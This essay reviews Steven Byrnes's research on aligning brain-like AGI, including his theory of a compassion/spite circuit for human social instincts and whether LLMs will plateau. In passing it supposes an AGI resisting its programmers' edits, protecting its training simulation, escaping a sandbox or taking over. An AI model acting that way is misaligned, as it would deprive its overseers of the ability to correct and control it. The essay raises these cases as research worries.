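Byrnes also asks what would happen if developers raised an AGI in virtual reality and then gave it access to the real world. It might go on feeling that only the simulation was real. He compares this to surveys about the "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that can give people any experience they want. When researchers ask people to suppose that their present lives are the simulation, many say they would rather stay. Developers could raise the AGI in a robot body instead, but Byrnes couldn't see how that would be practical or competitive. He didn't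 know if there was a third option.

Byrnes has since become less concerned about the AGI's upbringing. In the 2026 revision, he points out that a brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its first environment. He compares it to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and drops the habits that worked at home. He says developers should, as a starting point, "mostly forget about the childhood environment", because in the long run the AGI's behavior will depend on its reward function and the real world.

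If so, an attachment to the simulation should eventually fade. But Byrnes describes goslings as having a predictor that trains for a few hours and then stays fixed for life, and an AGI with a similar mechanism could keep its early attachments permanently. Even without that mechanism, an AGI that cared mainly about its simulation might act to protect it before the attachment faded. Elsewhere in the revision, he warns that a capable AI could plan around its programmers' attempts to edit it.

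He also wants developers to have a secure sandbox, an isolated environment where an "infant AGI" can learn while its motives are still forming. He accepts that the sandbox may be imperfect, because he hopes the AGI will no longer want to escape by the time it can. The AGI would therefore need good motives before it spent any time in the real world, which makes its first environment important. Byrnes still says in the conclusion to the series that "a much better plan" for training environments is needed.

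## What was planned for 2023, and what came of it?

Byrnes planned to spend 2023 much as he had spent the months since the summer. Within the main project, he wanted to read less and spend more time inventing theories and matching them to what he had read. He would still do some outreach to neuroscientists. He asked readers to tell him if they disagreed with any of these plans.

Byrnes set no deadlines or measurable targets, so the plan could hardly fail. It is better judged by whether he found a detailed explanation of even one human social instinct, which he lacked in December 2022. He did, but it took him two years, and the explanation is still a hypothesis.

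### Laughter and admiration

Byrnes wrote no review at the end of 2023, so the record of that year comes from his posts and his later comments on them. One of the main posts, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, belongs to the controlled-AGI plan. Developers would give an AGI desires they like at some point in its training, then hope that it still had desires they liked much later, as it kept learning and discovering new options.

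The social-instincts project produced *A Theory of Laughter*, posted on 23 August 2023. The post offers a starting point for explaining laughter and play, and Byrnes has since cited it as a simpler example of the kind of pseudocode he wants for social instincts in general.

The more important step came late in the year, when Byrnes guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He already suspected that brief flashes of empathy were behind many social instincts, but until then he had no specific instinct to try the idea on. He was still confused about how social status works, so he spent part of early 2024 sorting that out and replaced a flawed earlier post on liking and admiring.

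### How one circuit could produce compassion and spite

Byrnes spent most of the rest of 2024 working out how the drive might operate in the brain. Many of his leads were unproductive, and he now says an April post about spatial attention was wrong. Late in the year he published *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the fuller proposal he had been unable to write in 2022.

The 2024 theory addresses both problems he had left open: how innate circuits distinguish another person's feelings from your own, and why learning doesn't erase the response. It does this by giving the Steering Subsystem some control over what you pay attention to and when your predictors learn.

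To introduce this control, Byrnes gives the example of daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider skitters past. If your predictors learned from whatever you were thinking at that moment, you would start to find Taylor Swift frightening. In his account, the predictors learn only after the brainstem has drawn your attention to the spider.

Suppose a woman called Zoe walks into the room. Crude detectors in your brainstem respond to her face, voice or gait and switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) Learned predictors can switch it on too, even when you are only thinking about her.

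For a fraction of a second, the flag stops you from attending to your own body, and your cortex's model of feelings no longer has to match what you feel. The model instead settles into whatever fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe, so if she looks stressed, it settles into stress.

A predictor then turns this into a signal that innate circuits can use. It has learned from your own life to associate the conscious feeling of stress with a stressed body, and it gives the same output when you attribute that feeling to Zoe. The flag indicates to the Steering Subsystem that the output is about somebody else. The predictor learns only while you are attending to your own body, so it doesn't unlearn the response when your body is calm.

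If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, another predictor, which uses what you see, will learn that her arrival makes *you* stressed. The Steering Subsystem can therefore receive separate signals for how the situation makes you feel and how Zoe seems to feel.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he concedes that "simulation" may overstate it. You only need to have learned to associate something about Zoe with stress, without taking her perspective. The theory also implies that social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. You can imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, for example, but no innate circuit recognizes saxophones.

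Byrnes combines these parts into what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. When the flag is on and a predictor signals pleasure, the circuit registers that Zoe seems pleased. Another innate signal places her somewhere between friend and enemy. If she is a friend, her pleasure is rewarding to you and her displeasure is unpleasant, which gives you a motive for compassion. If she is an enemy, these reactions are reversed, which leads to spite and schadenfreude. The effect is stronger when the encounter feels important, so you might feel equally friendly towards a neighbor and your boss but react much more to your boss's mood.

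Byrnes was surprised to find that compassion and spite share a mechanism. This seems to conflict with his view, before and since, that an AGI could have compassion without schadenfreude. Both can be true if programmers can copy the shared circuit but never let its signal go below "friend". They would then have to decide whether an AGI should feel friendly towards someone who is trying to hurt people.

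The same circuit also explains the drive he had guessed at in 2023. It responds most strongly when Zoe makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments she is nearly always thinking about you. So you learn to want her to be pleased *with you*, without needing another circuit to detect what she is pleased about.

Byrnes uses this to explain why some people care more about admiration and others more about compassion. Someone who barely notices people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want admiration. He suggests that many autistic people are closer to the opposite, because they respond readily to people nearby but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

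He also changed his mind about whose admiration people want. He used to think it depended on how much they admire the other person, and now thinks it depends on how high-stakes their dealings with that person feel. For example, his nine-year-old craved his parents' approval but hardly cared about approval from a four-year-old who idolized him. The new view explains this well, but so many things can raise the stakes, from a person's height to their power over your life, that it could explain almost any other pattern too. To test it, someone would have to measure how aroused people are separately from whose praise they enjoy.

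### What remains untested

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the part on attention and empathy. He calls his accounts of specific instincts, the part an AGI developer would most want to copy, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

He doesn't know where the key neurons are. He guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, a region often involved in social behavior, and that the friend-or-enemy signal is somewhere nearby in the medial hypothalamus. He suggests that experimenters find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, trace where its signals go, and study each destination in turn. In *Social drives 1*, from November 2025, he still describes the circuit's groups of neurons as hypothesized. He also still calls the theory a "sketch" in the title of the preprint's third version,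 dated 27 May 2026.

Existing animal experiments don't settle the matter. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits a circuit that depends on friendship. But Byrnes points out that there could be a simpler explanation, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. He found no evidence on whether rats will make an effort to spite rats they hate.

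The theory predicts that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status relative to compassion. This prediction looks easier to check, because researchers could study it in humans without touching the hypothalamus. In 2022, Byrnes had feared that the experiments he needed would be impossible in people. He hasn't checked the prediction, and says that other factors could hide the effect.

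Byrnes is waiting for better data on the rest. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, and researchers haven't measured most of them yet. He hopes that connectomics, the mapping of all the connections in a brain, will speed this up. He thinks a complete map of a mouse brain could be years away rather than decades.

### From neuroscience to alignment

At the end of 2024, Byrnes put the social-instincts project on hold. He now had a rough idea of how the instincts worked and wanted to use it to work out what reward function a brain-like AGI should have and how developers should train and test the system. He expected to go back to neuroscience afterwards.

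Byrnes was still working on alignment a year later. In his 2025 review, he compares his research of 2024 to zipping down a street and that of 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He gives several reasons for the difference, including that neuroscience has plenty of existing experiments to draw on and that its questions definitely have answers. In 2022 he had used the point about answers to argue that his main project was tractable. It was a good reason to look for the brain's circuits, but it doesn't show that anyone can use them to build a safe AGI.

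In November 2025, Byrnes published two more posts on social instincts, which connected the 2024 circuit to everyday life. One covered sympathy and the other the desire for approval. His colleague Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote both posts. In December he called for a field devoted to designing reward functions.

Byrnes said that both plans had "severe issues" which might have no solution, and that he had no better ideas. He had also realized that the plans were two points on a spectrum of how heavily training sculpts an AGI's desires, but he disliked the whole spectrum.

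Byrnes's main worry about controlled AGI is that the AGI keeps learning. Developers might give it a desire that works well in the situations it understands at the time, but later it will meet new situations, invent new options and extend its old concepts to cover them. An AGI that wanted people to be free, for example, might have to decide whether a person whose brain it had redesigned still counted as free. Nothing guarantees that it would answer as its developers would. He is also uneasy about relying on a kind of motivation that no agent has ever had.

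Social-instinct AGI has a precedent in humans, but Byrnes worries that human instincts may have good effects only under the conditions in which people live. People think at human speed and live among others who can resist them. An AGI might need similar conditions for as long as it runs, not just during training, and Byrnes doubts that developers can provide them. He expects an AGI to be able to learn far faster than a person, so a competitive developer would drop human speed first.

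This worry weakens the best argument for the plan. Byrnes reasons that if humans can build a system that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to build one too. But humans would build theirs while keeping one another's power in check. The existence of a few kind people is evidence that human instincts can produce kindness in a human society, but it is much weaker evidence about how those instincts would work in a single mind that nobody can stop.

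At the end of 2025, Byrnes still couldn't say what would happen if someone built an AGI with something like human social instincts. His two next steps for 2026 were to answer that question and to work out how continuous learning affects an AGI's desires. His overall goal was to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove that it has no solution, or at least make progress toward either. In 2026 he returned to the question about social instincts in his notes on alignment through human-like social drives.

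Byrnes published his next review on 4 December 2026. He added a joke above it that likens "robustly positive" interventions against AI risk to mythical animals. He copied the description of his main concern from the previous year with minor updates, and says the concern hasn't changed since 2019, when he was a hobby blogger. He still believes that human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful.

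### Will LLMs level off first?

Nearly all of this work is for an AGI that doesn't exist. When people ask why he doesn't work on LLMs, Byrnes has two answers, which he calls diplomatic and undiplomatic.

Byrnes expects LLMs to stop improving before they reach AGI. He thinks they will keep getting more impressive as tools, but he doesn't expect them to become something like a new species, able to run the world without human help. In his 2024 review, he admitted that they hadn't leveled off yet and joked, "But any day now, right?" He repeated the joke in 2025.

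According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), AI capabilities were still improving exponentially on many measures early that year, and the pace may have recently increased as AI began to speed up its own development.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year. In February they estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%. That is slower than they had predicted, but the scenario was extremely fast, and a plateau would have lowered the figure.

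Byrnes can reply that none of this is AGI by his definition. In January 2026 he gave the example of an AI that could found a company and grow it without human help. When people give an AI a task, they have usually already decided what they want, and the task ends when the work is delivered. Someone running a company has to choose what to make, notice when the choice was wrong, and keep learning for years. An AI could get much better at assigned tasks and still be unable to run a company.

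That reply is a better defense of his definition than of his forecast. He expected LLMs to level off, but they have kept improving quickly. They could still level off before they can run a company, so his prediction hasn't failed, but it looks considerably less likely than in 2022. It is also hard to judge, because in 2024 he wrote that developers who weren't pursuing brain-like AGI would either fall short or gradually move towards brain-like methods. If an LLM developer reaches AGI after adding enough new machinery, people could argue about whether he was right.

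Unlike Byrnes, some alignment researchers expect developers to add continuous learning and executive function (the ability to manage one's own goals and attention) to LLMs, and expect these augmented systems to be the first that are capable of taking over. They therefore think researchers should work out now how the additions will change alignment, while using the strengths LLMs already have. They can still accept that a brain-like system might overtake the LLMs. Recent progress in LLMs fits their view better than Byrnes's, because only his view requires that progress to stall.

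Byrnes's diplomatic argument for working on brain-like AGI holds even if LLM progress doesn't stall. He argues that nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will use, and safety researchers should prepare for several kinds. He says that far fewer people work on the brain-like kind than on LLMs. This is a good argument for having a few people work on brain-like AGI even if it is the less likely outcome. It is weaker if LLM-based AGI is only a few years away, because brain-like AGI might then arrive in a world that other AGIs had already transformed.

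Some of his work would be useful in either case. If an LLM kept learning after its release, it would raise the same question that worries him about controlled AGI: whether the desires its developers gave it would survive what it learned. Research on the compassion/spite circuit is more narrowly useful, mainly to someone writing a reward function for an AGI that learns what to want from it.
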